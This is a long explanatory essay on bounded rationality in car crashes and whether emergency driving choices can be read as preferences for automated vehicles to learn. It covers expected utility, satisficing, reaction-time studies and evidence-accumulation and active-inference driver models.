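# Bounded rationality in accidents, and whether emergency choices can be learned as preferences

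## What are rational choice, bounded rationality and preference?

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, information, attention and computing power. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, often through choices that people can take minutes or years to make, such as chess moves and retirement savings. A driver about to crash has perhaps a second to choose. How drivers use that second now matters in practice because some engineers building automated vehicles, which drive themselves for part or all of a trip, want the software to learn from people how to act when a crash is coming.

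Suppose an oncoming truck drifts into a driver's lane while a pedestrian stands on the verge beside her. The driver has about a second to act. She can brake and stay in her lane, where the truck may hit her, or steer onto the verge, where she will hit the pedestrian. She steers, and the pedestrian dies. Her choice may show that she valued her own life above his, but this depends on how she came to steer, which theories of choice explain quite differently.

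### The expected-utility agent

In the standard theory of rational choice, a decision-maker picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* builds the theory from acts, which the agent can perform, states of the world, which she cannot control, and outcomes, which follow from an act and a state together. Each outcome o has a utility U(o), a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an act A is then

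EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes and P(o given A) is the probability of outcome o if she does A. With invented numbers, the driver's choice looks like this:

| | Truck returns to its lane (probability 0.5) | Truck stays in her lane (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | nobody hurt (utility 10) | head-on collision (utility 0) |
| Steer onto verge | pedestrian dies (utility 4) | pedestrian dies (utility 4) |

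Braking scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and steering scores 4, so an expected-utility agent brakes. But this choice is sensitive to the numbers. She should steer if the truck's chance of getting back into its lane is below 0.4. At even odds, she should also steer if she gives the pedestrian's death a utility of 6 instead of 4, even though she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. The choice therefore depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as on their ranking. The utilities need not be selfish, since a driver who would rather die than kill a stranger gives the head-on collision a higher utility than the pedestrian's death.

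John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 under what conditions such numbers exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives a version of these conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, and her comparisons never run in a circle. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, so for any three outcomes she ranks, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one (in the table, a 40 per cent chance of nobody getting hurt). Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which she prefers. If her preferences meet these conditions, a utility function exists whose expected value ranks gambles exactly as she does.

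Even the first condition is hard to meet when lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. More reflection might or might not help her decide.

Besides being consistent, the driver would have to know her options, attach a probability to each outcome, hold stable preferences and have time to do the calculation in order to use the formula on the road. She does not know how likely the truck is to pull back or whether the pedestrian will jump clear, and there may be a gap behind him that she never notices. These limits make expected utility theory a poor guess at how she decided, but they do not refute it as an account of how people ought to choose, which is how philosophers mostly use it.

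### Bounded rationality and satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon called the demands of the classical theory severe and saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform its computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed an alternative, which he named bounded rationality two years later. In the 1955 model, a person judges outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory instead of ranking them on a fine scale of utility. The threshold for a satisfactory outcome is her aspiration level. She considers options one at a time and takes the first that meets this level. If none does, the level tends to fall. Simon later called this process satisficing.

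Simon's examples were a house seller, who accepts the first offer above some price, and a chess player, who looks for a good move rather than the best one. This can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions and had to examine fewer than 100 variations, out of about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ones when looking sixteen moves ahead.

Simon also distinguished the options open to a person from the options she considers. The gap behind the pedestrian is open to the driver but plays no part in her choice if she never sees it. How fast she can move her foot limits her options, just as the width of the road does.

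For a satisficer, the order in which options come to mind can decide the outcome, and Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict that order for something like a chess move. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to read values off crashes. If steering occurred to the driver first and looked survivable, she took it without ever comparing it with braking. Her steering then shows that it cleared her aspiration level. It does not show that she ranked it above the alternative. (How far real drivers compare options at all is a matter for crash records and simulator studies.)

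Researchers disagree about whether such bounds make people choose badly. From the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected cases in which people's quick judgements are wrong. One concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab was Blue. Most people put the chance that it was Blue at about 80 per cent, but under probability theory it is 12/29, or about 41 per cent, because so few of the cabs are Blue. On this view bounds cause errors, and a better-equipped mind would not use the shortcuts behind such quick judgements.

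The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators hold that many shortcuts are good methods for the settings in which people use them. Part of their evidence is that tallying, which counts the points for and against with equal weights, has predicted new cases better than linear regression on many data sets, particularly when there was little data to learn from. A simple rule is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kahneman and Tversky considered their dispute with Gigerenzer merely terminological, while Gigerenzer's side thought it was about the standard for judging decisions.

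Suppose the driver habitually steers away from whatever comes at her, and in this emergency doing so kills a pedestrian. The habit could still be as good a rule as anyone can follow in a second, since most of the near-misses in a lifetime of driving happen where the roadside is empty. An observer who sees only the crash cannot tell whether she made a bad decision or followed a decent rule in an unusual case. Either way, the habit need not reflect any view about pedestrians.

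### Revealed, stated and considered preference

In the sense that philosophers and economists share, a preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another. There are several ways to find out what someone prefers, and they do not always give the same result.

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what someone does. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice and leave out mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X when Y is also available. By that definition, the driver has revealed that hitting the pedestrian is at least as good to her as braking. Critics reply that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If she thought the man would jump clear, or never saw him, the same turn of the wheel is compatible with quite different values.

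A stated preference is a preference inferred from what someone says or picks in a hypothetical case. Asking people has the advantage of covering choices that nobody faces in real life. How much weight an answer deserves depends partly on whether it counts as one more piece of behaviour or as a report on the speaker's own mind.

The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a considered preference as what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no easy way to work out a person's considered preferences from their actual ones.

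For the driver, the three can all differ. Her steering, taken at face value, reveals a preference for her own survival. A month earlier, she may have said in a survey that a car should always spare pedestrians. A year later, after learning from the crash report that the truck was already turning back, she may decide that a car in her position should brake hard in its lane and never leave the road, whoever is standing there. Each of these could reasonably count as what she wants.

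Economists usually take people's choices as the measure of their true interests. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, argue that this often fails, because choices reflect people's mistakes as well as what they want. They list warning signs, and at least three fit the driver: passive choice, complexity and limited personal experience. Their clearest evidence is on passive choice, from four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, 25 to 43 per cent of employees had joined when they had to opt in, and 86 to 96 per cent when they were enrolled unless they opted out. The two sets of figures cannot both show what employees thought of saving. Holding the wheel straight is also a default, and hardly anyone gets practice at head-on collisions. The savings evidence applies to drivers only by analogy, but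 savers had months to correct themselves, whereas a driver in an emergency does not. Beshears and colleagues still want economists to use behaviour as evidence, but to combine it with other methods, such as asking people what they prefer and looking at what well-informed people choose.

### Reward inference and the logistic choice rule

Computer scientists call the same problem reward inference, which means estimating the values behind behaviour from observed choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is one family of methods for doing this. The analyst writes down several candidate sets of values, works out what a person with each set would probably do, and gives more weight to the candidates that best predict what the person did.

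The middle step needs a model of how the person chooses, and much depends on that model. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example from simulated driving. A driver who plans far ahead makes the same manoeuvre whether she prefers high or low speed, so an observer cannot learn her preference from her driving. A driver who plans only a short way ahead starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she does not. An observer who knows that she plans this way can therefore learn more about her preference than about the better planner's.

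The most common model of the chooser is the noisy-rational, or logistic, choice rule. For two options A and B with values vA and vB, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(vA − vB)))

The parameter b measures how reliably she picks the better option. At b = 0 she picks either option with equal probability, whatever is at stake. As b grows, she comes closer to choosing the better option every time. For values in between, she is most likely to make a mistake when the two options are nearly equal in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives this as the rule's main merit.

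How much a choice reveals about preferences depends heavily on b. Suppose the driver values braking at 5, and an analyst thinks it equally likely that she values the pedestrian's death at 4 or 6. She steers. If b is 5, steering had a probability of 0.993 under the higher value and 0.007 under the lower, so the analyst is now more than 99 per cent sure that the higher value is right and that the driver minds the death less. If b is 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, and the analyst has learned almost nothing. The analyst sees the same turn of the wheel in both cases and cannot infer b from a single crash.

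There are reasons to think it was low. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a 2025 paper, describes a decision-maker who runs short of time and chooses at random. It models such people by adding random noise to the value of each option and assuming they choose the one with the higher total. If the noise is normally distributed, the resulting curve is very close to the logistic one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that analysts usually fix b as a single constant, although people are more prone to bias under time pressure. They lower b for judgements that look biased, so these count for less. But bias, unlike noise, pushes choices in one direction, and Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than making no inference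 at all.

The logistic rule describes bounded rationality in one sense. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that Ortega and Braun derived a rule of this form as the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent and has a limited budget for finding out which actions are good. Here b stands for the budget, which is small for a driver with one second to act. However, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that a person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly to follow the rule perfectly. I think both are right about the mathematics, but the second point is more serious for emergencies. The rule allows for unreliable choices but assumes that the person values every action correctly, so it does not fit a driver who never saw the pedestrian.

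### The trolley problem and the unavoidable crash

Philosophers discussed a version of the driver's predicament long before automated vehicles existed. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram whose only choice is which of two tracks to take. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named this the trolley problem. The puzzle is mainly why people's judgements change with the details. Most approve of diverting the tram to save five, but most disapprove of pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop it. The version for road vehicles is the unavoidable-crash dilemma, in which some collision will happen and the only choice is whom or what the vehicle hits.

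The best-known collection of such dilemmas is the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reproduces one of its questions, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a barrier, its passengers die: a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. The data set covers 492,921 volunteers. They gave stated preferences between two listed options whose outcomes the question presents as certain, whereas the driver facing the truck had no such list and could not be certain of the outcomes.

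Some designers already train software on answers of this kind. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, wrote 200 imminent-collision cases and had raters choose the more ethical response from pairs. They fitted a model of the raters' values with the logistic rule, in effect with b set to 1, and then trained a driving policy to score well on that model. The policy could hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. It could not brake, because the system is meant to step in only when braking cannot prevent the collision. The trained policy agreed with a rule of minimising casualties in only 42.5 per cent of test cases. In about half of the scenarios it departed from that rule in favour of self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded.

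There were two raters, both from a college population, so we can't generalize the result to people at large. Mbrice and colleagues describe the raters' leaning both as a bias in the training signal and as ethics as people live it. A designer would want to correct a bias but follow lived ethics. The driver's turn of the wheel, her survey answer and her view a year later could each be either, so it is unclear which of these three kinds of preference, if any, a car's designers should try to learn.

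## What do drivers do in the last seconds before a crash?

How much a driver's last manoeuvre can reveal about her values depends on how much time she had to choose it. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres each second. If it brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops in v²/2a = 13.9²/16, or about 12 metres. If the driver takes a second to start braking, the total stopping distance rises to about 26 metres.

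Half a second either way can decide the outcome. Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane 20 metres ahead:

| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 6.9 m | stops 1 m short |
| 1 second | 13.9 m | hits at about 35 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 20.8 m | hits at 50 km/h, before braking starts |

Steering round the obstacle takes time too. If the car can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² and must move over by 2 metres, the swerve lasts √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds. At 50 km/h the car travels about 12 metres in that time, roughly the same distance it needs to stop. At 100 km/h it needs about 25 metres to swerve but 48 to stop, because swerving distance grows in proportion to speed while stopping distance grows with its square. So at higher speeds a driver can often steer around something she cannot stop for, if there is room and she keeps control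 of the car.

### How quickly drivers brake

Traffic researchers have often treated reaction time as a fixed number. In a much-cited 2000 review, Green put it at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected one such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver in the example above would hit the stationary car at full speed.

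In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) argue against using a fixed brake reaction time. They studied 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes, all of them rear-end. Most of the recordings came from an American project that put instruments in the cars of 3,147 drivers and recorded more than 80 million kilometres of driving. The rest came from cars, trucks and buses in commercial fleets.

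Their explanation is based on looming, the growth of an object's image in the eye as it gets closer. A vehicle of width W at distance D fills an angle of about W/D. If the gap closes at speed v, that angle grows at Wv/D². Dividing the growth rate by the angle gives v/D, which is one over the time left until collision. A driver can therefore see how soon she will hit something without knowing its size, its distance or her own speed. A value of 0.2 per second means the collision is about five seconds away if nobody changes speed.

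That value was a fairly sharp threshold. In 142 events, the driver looked back at the road after looming had already reached the threshold. In 141 of these, the driver began braking within a second, and the average was 0.42 seconds. The more urgent the situation, the sooner drivers started braking and the faster they then increased the braking force. Drivers who were already watching the road when looming reached the threshold varied more. Of these 122 drivers, 80 began braking within the next second, 20 had already begun and 22 took longer.

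On this account, much of a long "reaction time" passes before the driver sees anything alarming. When the brake lights ahead come on, she has no reason yet to expect a crash, and she responds quickly once the image of the car ahead starts to grow. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge a selection problem, since drivers who eased off early never came close enough to a crash to enter the sample. The timings therefore describe people who were already in trouble, but those are the people whose choices matter here. They brake in response to what they see, so a late response isn't evidence that they cared less about the person in front.

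### Braking when steering would have worked

Braking was also nearly universal. Drivers braked, with or without steering, in 309 (96 per cent) of the 323 events that Markkula and colleagues could analyse. In four they only steered, and in the other ten they did nothing and crashed. The share who braked is high partly because of how the projects found their events. A near-crash by definition called for a rapid manoeuvre, and computers flagged many candidates by sharp changes in speed. In crashes alone, 90 per cent of drivers braked.

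Braking is often the right response in a rear-end conflict, so these figures cannot show whether drivers brake too much. Crashes at junctions are more informative. *What Does a Driver in Emergency Situation* (Malaterre, 1989) reports that drivers could have avoided 35 per cent of crashes by choosing the right manoeuvre, according to reconstructions of real accidents. At junctions in particular, they swerved less than they could have. In *Emergency Manuever Experimentation Using a Driving Simulator* (1991), Lechner and Malaterre put 49 drivers through an unexpected emergency at a simulated junction. Most braked, and only one in five avoided the collision. Lechner and Malaterre concluded that more would have escaped by swerving, and that faster reactions would have helped little.

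Drivers who brake without steering may still have considered steering. When Malaterre's team put people in simulated emergencies in the laboratory, most preferred to brake first, then steer in front of or behind the obstacle if they still had to, and they gave reasons for this plan. They swerved without braking only when braking was plainly hopeless or when they had a clear view and enough room. On the road, however, hard braking usually locked the wheels, and a car with locked wheels can't be steered. Anti-lock brakes have since mostly solved this problem, so the same habit works better in a modern car than it did in the 1980s, even though drivers' reasons and values may not have changed.

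More recent work suggests that drivers usually avoid a crash when they can see a clear escape path. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, had 64 people drive in a simulator until an oncoming car came into their lane. Each person met this only once, because a second incursion would hardly have surprised them. Two versions of the event had a clear escape path, and 19 of 21 drivers avoided the crash in one and 20 of 21 in the other. In the third, drivers could not tell where the oncoming car would go next, and 19 of 22 crashed.

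The versions differed in how the oncoming car moved, so some of the gap may come from how hard it was to avoid. Still, a fall from 93 per cent success to 14 per cent is far too large to blame on careless or selfish drivers in one group. Johnson and colleagues also warn against hindsight bias. Someone who watches a recording and knows which way the other car went can easily call a swerve irrational, but the driver had to commit herself before the other car did. The warning applies to the 35 per cent figure too, since whoever reconstructs an accident knows how it ended. (Engström and Johnson work for Waymo, which develops automated vehicles and has an interest in how researchers judge human drivers.)

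### Freezing, panic and expert decisions

Crash recordings show what drivers did but not what went on in their heads. Research on other emergencies helps a little, because survivors and professionals can describe their experience, though none of these emergencies is quite like a car crash.

Some people do nothing. Leach (2004), in *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency*, reviewed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies, and found that witnesses often described victims freezing. He explains that events moved faster than people can process information. Leach (2011), in *Survival psychology*, gives the example of a 1985 engine fire on a Boeing 737 at Manchester airport that killed 55 people. Some passengers sat still in their seats until the smoke reached them. He also quotes a man whom terrorists took hostage on another aircraft.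 When the man saw the gun, he "gawped" instead of ducking, running or shouting. He thought this lasted about two seconds, which is longer than any of the delays in the table above.

Testimony of this kind is no guide to how common freezing is, because nobody counted the people who behaved sensibly. Freezing was fairly rare in the rear-end recordings, with no manoeuvre in about one crash in ten. Training may explain the difference, since drivers practise braking every day, whereas hardly any passenger has practised getting out of a burning aircraft. Leach (2005), in *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency*, proposes that the part of the mind that plans new actions is too slow to help during an emergency and instead serves to prepare responses beforehand. People with a prepared response carry it out, while those without one do something stereotyped or freeze. A brief freeze may help people assess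 a risk and decide what to do, according to the Leiden Psychology Blog's *Like a deer caught in the headlights*, but at 50 km/h a car travels 14 metres during a one-second pause.

There is much less evidence for panic, in the sense of a selfish and senseless rush. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, reviews research on emergency evacuations and finds that people leaving buildings generally act sensibly to achieve their goals and help one another. This is good evidence against the idea that danger stops people from reasoning. It applies only partly to drivers, because people in a burning building often have minutes to act and can talk to each other. Crowd researchers writing in Scientific American suggest that if panic exists, the word better fits the fear and helplessness of a person alone than the behaviour of a crowd. Drivers are often alone, and any passengers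 have no time to advise them.

The best-known study of expert decisions under pressure is about firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. They had 23 years of experience on average. Each described a difficult incident, and the interviewers then went back over every point at which he could have acted differently. The commanders showed signs of comparing two or more options at fewer than 12 per cent of these 156 points. At more than 80 per cent, they recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that usually goes with it. Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision. It is close to Herbert Simon's satisficing, with experience determining which option comes to mind first.

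Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the commanders were recalling events that were often months old, and that people do not have full access to their own thinking. They tried to reduce the risk of hearing what they hoped to hear by first asking about deliberate comparison, and looking for other descriptions only when the commander could not describe one. This makes the low figure for comparison more believable.

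A driver facing a head-on collision has even less time than most of these commanders and, unlike them, has little experience of the kind of emergency she faces. If she too acts by recognition, she probably recognises an everyday situation in which something is in the way and the usual response is to brake. This would explain why braking is so common without assuming anything about how she values the people involved.

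### Where the expected-utility agent breaks down

An expected-utility agent considers every act open to her and picks the best. Some drivers consider none. In 11 of the 357 events that Markkula and colleagues collected, the driver's eyes were still off the road at impact or closest approach. The evidence is less direct for drivers who were looking. Lechner and Malaterre's drivers may have missed the gap or seen it and thought it too risky, and the outcome is the same either way. Klein and colleagues had to press firefighters to identify the alternatives at each point, because the firefighters rarely saw themselves as choosing from a set. If experienced officers overlook alternatives that an interviewer can find later, a surprised driver presumably overlooks some too.

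She would also need a probability for each outcome. In the uncertain version of Johnson and colleagues' experiment, drivers had little basis for one and did badly. Malaterre adds that drivers' judgments of whether they could still brake or swerve in time varied greatly, both between people and for the same person on different occasions. Expected utility theory can handle uncertainty as long as the agent has some probability in mind, and even an ideal agent in the third group might have crashed. The difficulty is greater for an observer who wants to infer the driver's values. In the example of the truck and the pedestrian, the better choice changed when the chance of the truck pulling back reached 0.4. If the driver's estimate wavers between 0.3 and 0.5, her choice can change from one moment to the next even though her values don't.

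Drivers who looked back at a looming vehicle took 0.42 seconds on average to start braking, including the time to move a foot, which leaves very little time to weigh outcomes. Klein and colleagues cite two experiments, by Zakay and Wooler and by Rouse, in which people who had learned analytic methods of decision-making did better when they had enough time, but there was no sign that the methods helped when time was short. These findings don't rule out comparison, since a person can weigh options without being aware of it. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) reproduces drivers' timing with a computer model that compares a limited number of plans. Drivers seem to have too little time to compare every option fully, but they may be able to make a rough comparison of two or three.

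The theory also assumes that the agent does what she has chosen. The clearest counterexamples come from parachuting. Leach describes a man with more than 2,300 jumps who died when his main parachute failed and he did not open his reserve. Such cases made up 11 per cent of parachuting deaths in American records from the 1990s. Unless the man was unconscious or wanted to die, his inaction had nothing to do with his preferences, yet a strict revealed-preference reading would imply that he preferred dying to opening his reserve.

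Leach and a colleague looked for the cause by testing novice and experienced parachutists on a working-memory task, which required them to hold words in mind while doing something else. Both groups did worse shortly before a jump than on a day without one. They were not tested during a malfunction, so the link to these deaths is a reasonable guess. Other emergencies produce similar failures. An article in The Psychologist mentions people who suffocated because they had not opened the filters on their gas masks. Jarrett (2008), in *Why so many people perish needlessly in emergencies*, mentions air-crash passengers who endanger themselves by inflating their life-jackets too early.

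The evidence for driving is thinner. Prynne and Martin (1995), in *Braking Behaviour in Emergencies*, argue that an emergency calls for harder braking and steering than drivers ever use in ordinary traffic, but that immediate reactions are automatic and so tend to stay within the usual range. A driver who wants to stop as hard as she can may therefore press the pedal too gently. Prynne and Martin say that this has always been difficult to prove, and Markkula and colleagues note that drivers in earlier studies often did brake close to the vehicle's limit. The evidence for a gap between intention and action is therefore strong in unfamiliar emergencies but weaker for braking, which drivers practise daily. Steering hard at speed is probably closer to an unfamiliar emergency, since few drivers ever practise it.

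### A mistake or a good habit?

A defender of rational choice can answer that a habit that fails in one crash may still be a good rule, and that braking first is about the best a driver with human eyesight and reflexes can do.

Braking has advantages over swerving. Even when it starts too late to prevent a crash, it makes the impact less severe. Hitting a stationary car at 35 km/h instead of 50 releases about half the energy. A failed swerve may send the car into the obstacle at nearly full speed, or into someone who was never in danger. Drivers also adjust their response to the situation, which a blind reflex would not do. They brake sooner and harder as the threat becomes more urgent, and in the 2025 simulator study, 39 of the 42 drivers who had a clear way out avoided the crash.

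On the other side, a different manoeuvre would have prevented 35 per cent of the accidents, and one in five drivers escaped at the simulated junction. But a collection of accidents includes only the occasions when a habit failed, so a rule that prevents 99 crashes in 100 will look useless to someone who studies only the hundredth. The junction experiment has a similar weakness because it tests a single scenario where swerving happens to work, which makes a driver who usually does well by braking look incompetent.

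Better evidence would come from a representative sample of emergencies, including near misses. For each one, researchers could work out what would have happened if the driver had followed a rule of braking first, or a rule of swerving whenever there seemed to be room, allowing for human delays and errors in both cases. If braking first does less harm overall, it is a good rule despite its failures at junctions. The comparison must use only what the driver could see at the time. If a planner with the same view of the road and the same half-second delay would also have crashed in most of the uncertain incursions, then those 19 drivers made no correctable mistake.

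Training offers another test. Leach's account implies that a prepared response can work where an improvised one cannot. If some hours of practice at swerving let drivers avoid more crashes in the same second without causing new ones, then people can learn a better response than the untrained habit, even though the habit was the best those drivers had before. Malaterre doubted that training would have this result, since a failed swerve can be much worse than a failed stop.

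These tests could show whether the driver's habit was a good one for staying alive, but not whether she held any view about the man on the verge. Testing for such a view would require changing only the person standing in the escape path while keeping the road, the truck and the time available the same. Some simulator studies of moral dilemmas attempt this.

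## How can a decision made in one second be modelled?

Even when an experiment changes only the person in the escape path, we still need a model of the driver to interpret the results. If fewer drivers steer towards a child than towards an adult, they may value the child's life more, or they may have noticed the child sooner or had more time to turn away. The logistic rule uses one number, b, for everything that makes a driver's actions differ from her values. More detailed models represent the decision from moment to moment, and they separate what the driver wants from what she cannot do in a second.

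### Evidence accumulation

Psychologists developed evidence accumulation models for quick laboratory judgements, such as whether a string of letters is a word. A person gathers noisy evidence and responds once the total reaches a threshold. The most common version is

dD = v dt + σ dW

where D is the evidence so far, v is the strength of the signal and dt is a short interval of time. The last term adds random noise of size σ, which pushes the total up or down at every instant. The response starts when D reaches the threshold a.

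If braking is the only possible response, the average time to reach the threshold is a/v, where a is the threshold and v is the strength of the signal. With a threshold of 1 and a signal of 2 per second, a driver decides after half a second on average. Halving the signal or doubling the threshold doubles this to one second. The time needed to see the hazard and move a foot is a separate delay in most versions of the model.

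On the road the signal changes while the driver watches. Suppose it equals looming, measured as one over the time left until collision, and that she looks up T seconds before hitting a stationary car. Looming is then 1/(T − t) after t seconds. Without noise, the evidence adds up to ln(T/(T − t)), which reaches a threshold a at

t = T(1 − e<sup>−a</sup>)

With an invented threshold of 0.3, a driver who looks up two seconds before impact takes 0.5 seconds to decide to brake, and one who looks up five seconds before impact takes 1.3 seconds. The same person's reaction time therefore depends on when she looks up. Under a rival rule, by which she brakes as soon as looming exceeds 0.2 per second, she would decide at once in both cases.

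*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Seven of these compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five favoured accumulation, one favoured it in part and one favoured the threshold. This is weaker support than five independent studies would give, because two of the five analysed the same data and the other three share an author, who also co-wrote the review.

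With two possible responses, such as braking and steering, the total starts between two thresholds, a and −a, and the driver does whichever it reaches first. If it starts exactly halfway, the probability of choosing the option that the signal favours is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/σ²))

This is the logistic rule again. If v is the difference in value between the options, b equals 2a/σ², so b is large when the driver waits for a lot of evidence and small when she is hurried or the evidence is noisy. One option may also have a head start, perhaps because it is a habit, in which case the total starts nearer that option's threshold. The table uses v = 1 and σ = 1, and its last column gives the worse option a head start of 0.25.

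| Threshold a | Average decision time, no head start | Better option chosen, no head start | Better option chosen, worse one has a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.93 s | 98% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.76 s | 88% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 s | 73% | 46% |

A driver with two seconds to decide nearly always picks the option she values more, and the other option's head start hardly matters. With a quarter of a second, she picks the option she values less more often than not, although her values have not changed. An analyst who fitted a plain logistic rule to her hurried choices would wrongly conclude that she preferred the worse option.

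Time pressure may also lower the threshold during a single decision. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2024), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, studied drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. Most drivers took longer to decide to go when the gap was longer. A fixed threshold predicts the opposite, because a longer gap is stronger evidence for going. A model whose threshold falls as the oncoming car gets closer could reproduce the result, because drivers facing a short gap have to decide on less evidence.

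An accumulation model can represent a driver's goals through its signal, if the signal measures the difference in value between two options. Most braking models do not represent goals, because braking is the only response and the model predicts only its timing. The noise and the delay for seeing and moving represent limits on the driver's abilities. The threshold is harder to classify, since a late response would appear as a high threshold whether the driver is slow or wants to avoid braking unnecessarily.

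### A driver who re-plans when surprised

Schumann and colleagues include accumulation in a larger model that also chooses the manoeuvre. The model is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which people act to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. In this theory, preferences are expressed as probabilities, so a driver who wants to stay in her lane gives a high probability to observing herself there, and an unwelcome event such as a crash counts as surprising.

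The simulation moves in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, the simulated driver first observes only the other vehicle's visual angle and how fast that angle is growing, and cannot detect growth below 0.00215 radians per second. A driver catching up at 2 m/s with a car 1.72 metres wide therefore does not notice the gap closing until the car is within 40 metres.

Next the simulated driver predicts what the other vehicle will do over the following six seconds by sampling 75 possible futures, favouring those in which the other driver obeys the norms of the road. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, a preprint of the model by Schumann, Engström and colleagues, gives an oncoming car's position in the wrong lane a fiftieth of the weight of a position in its own. Without such a bias, she brakes or moves aside for oncoming cars that are doing nothing wrong. Once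 another vehicle breaks a norm, she stops relying on it to comply.

She then checks her current plan. Its score is the average, over the predicted futures, of ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that her preferences give to an observation o. Her surprise ε is the gap between the best possible score and the score she now expects. The surprise adds up from step to step:

E<sub>t</sub> = E<sub>t−1</sub> + λε<sub>t</sub>

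When E reaches 1, she makes a new plan. Until then she keeps the old plan and only extends it by a step, much as Herbert Simon's satisficer keeps an option that is good enough.

In the published model, λ is about 1.1 millionths, and a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s adds a cost of 10,000 for every step after the impact. If all her predicted futures contain such a collision three seconds ahead, E rises by about 0.17 in the first step and reaches 1 after 1.2 seconds (ignoring smaller costs). If only half of them do, E takes about 2 seconds to reach 1. She therefore reacts later when she is unsure what the other driver will do, even though she dislikes the crash just as much.

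To make a new plan, she samples 100 sequences of braking and steering, keeps the best ten, samples 100 more that resemble those, and repeats this for ten rounds. She then chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is the negative of the sum of its preference score and a bonus for reducing her uncertainty. Moving her foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds.

Removing the bonus made no significant difference in these experiments except to reaction times behind a braking car, and Schumann and colleagues accept that the model could perhaps do without it here. Without the bonus, the model is close to the expected-utility agent, because averaging ln p(o) over possible futures gives an expected utility with U(o) = ln p(o). The simulated driver differs from that agent in that she sees poorly, trusts other drivers, reconsiders only after a delay and chooses from a short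 list of plans.

### Three tests against human drivers

In the first test, a lead vehicle braked suddenly. In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds. The simulated driver took 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 seconds to notice the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move its foot. Over 896 runs, it reacted later when the gap was longer and braked harder when a crash was closer. Both patterns match human data. It also braked at low speeds and swerved at high ones, but few human results are detailed enough to compare with this.

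The second test repeated the simulator study in which an oncoming car entered the driver's lane. The simulated driver usually escaped in the two versions with a clear way out. In the uncertain version, it crashed in 82 per cent of runs, while 19 of the 22 people crashed. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 52 per cent. Considering too few plans therefore explains some of the crashes, but many remained because the simulated driver was uncertain where the other car was going and predicted that it would return to its lane.

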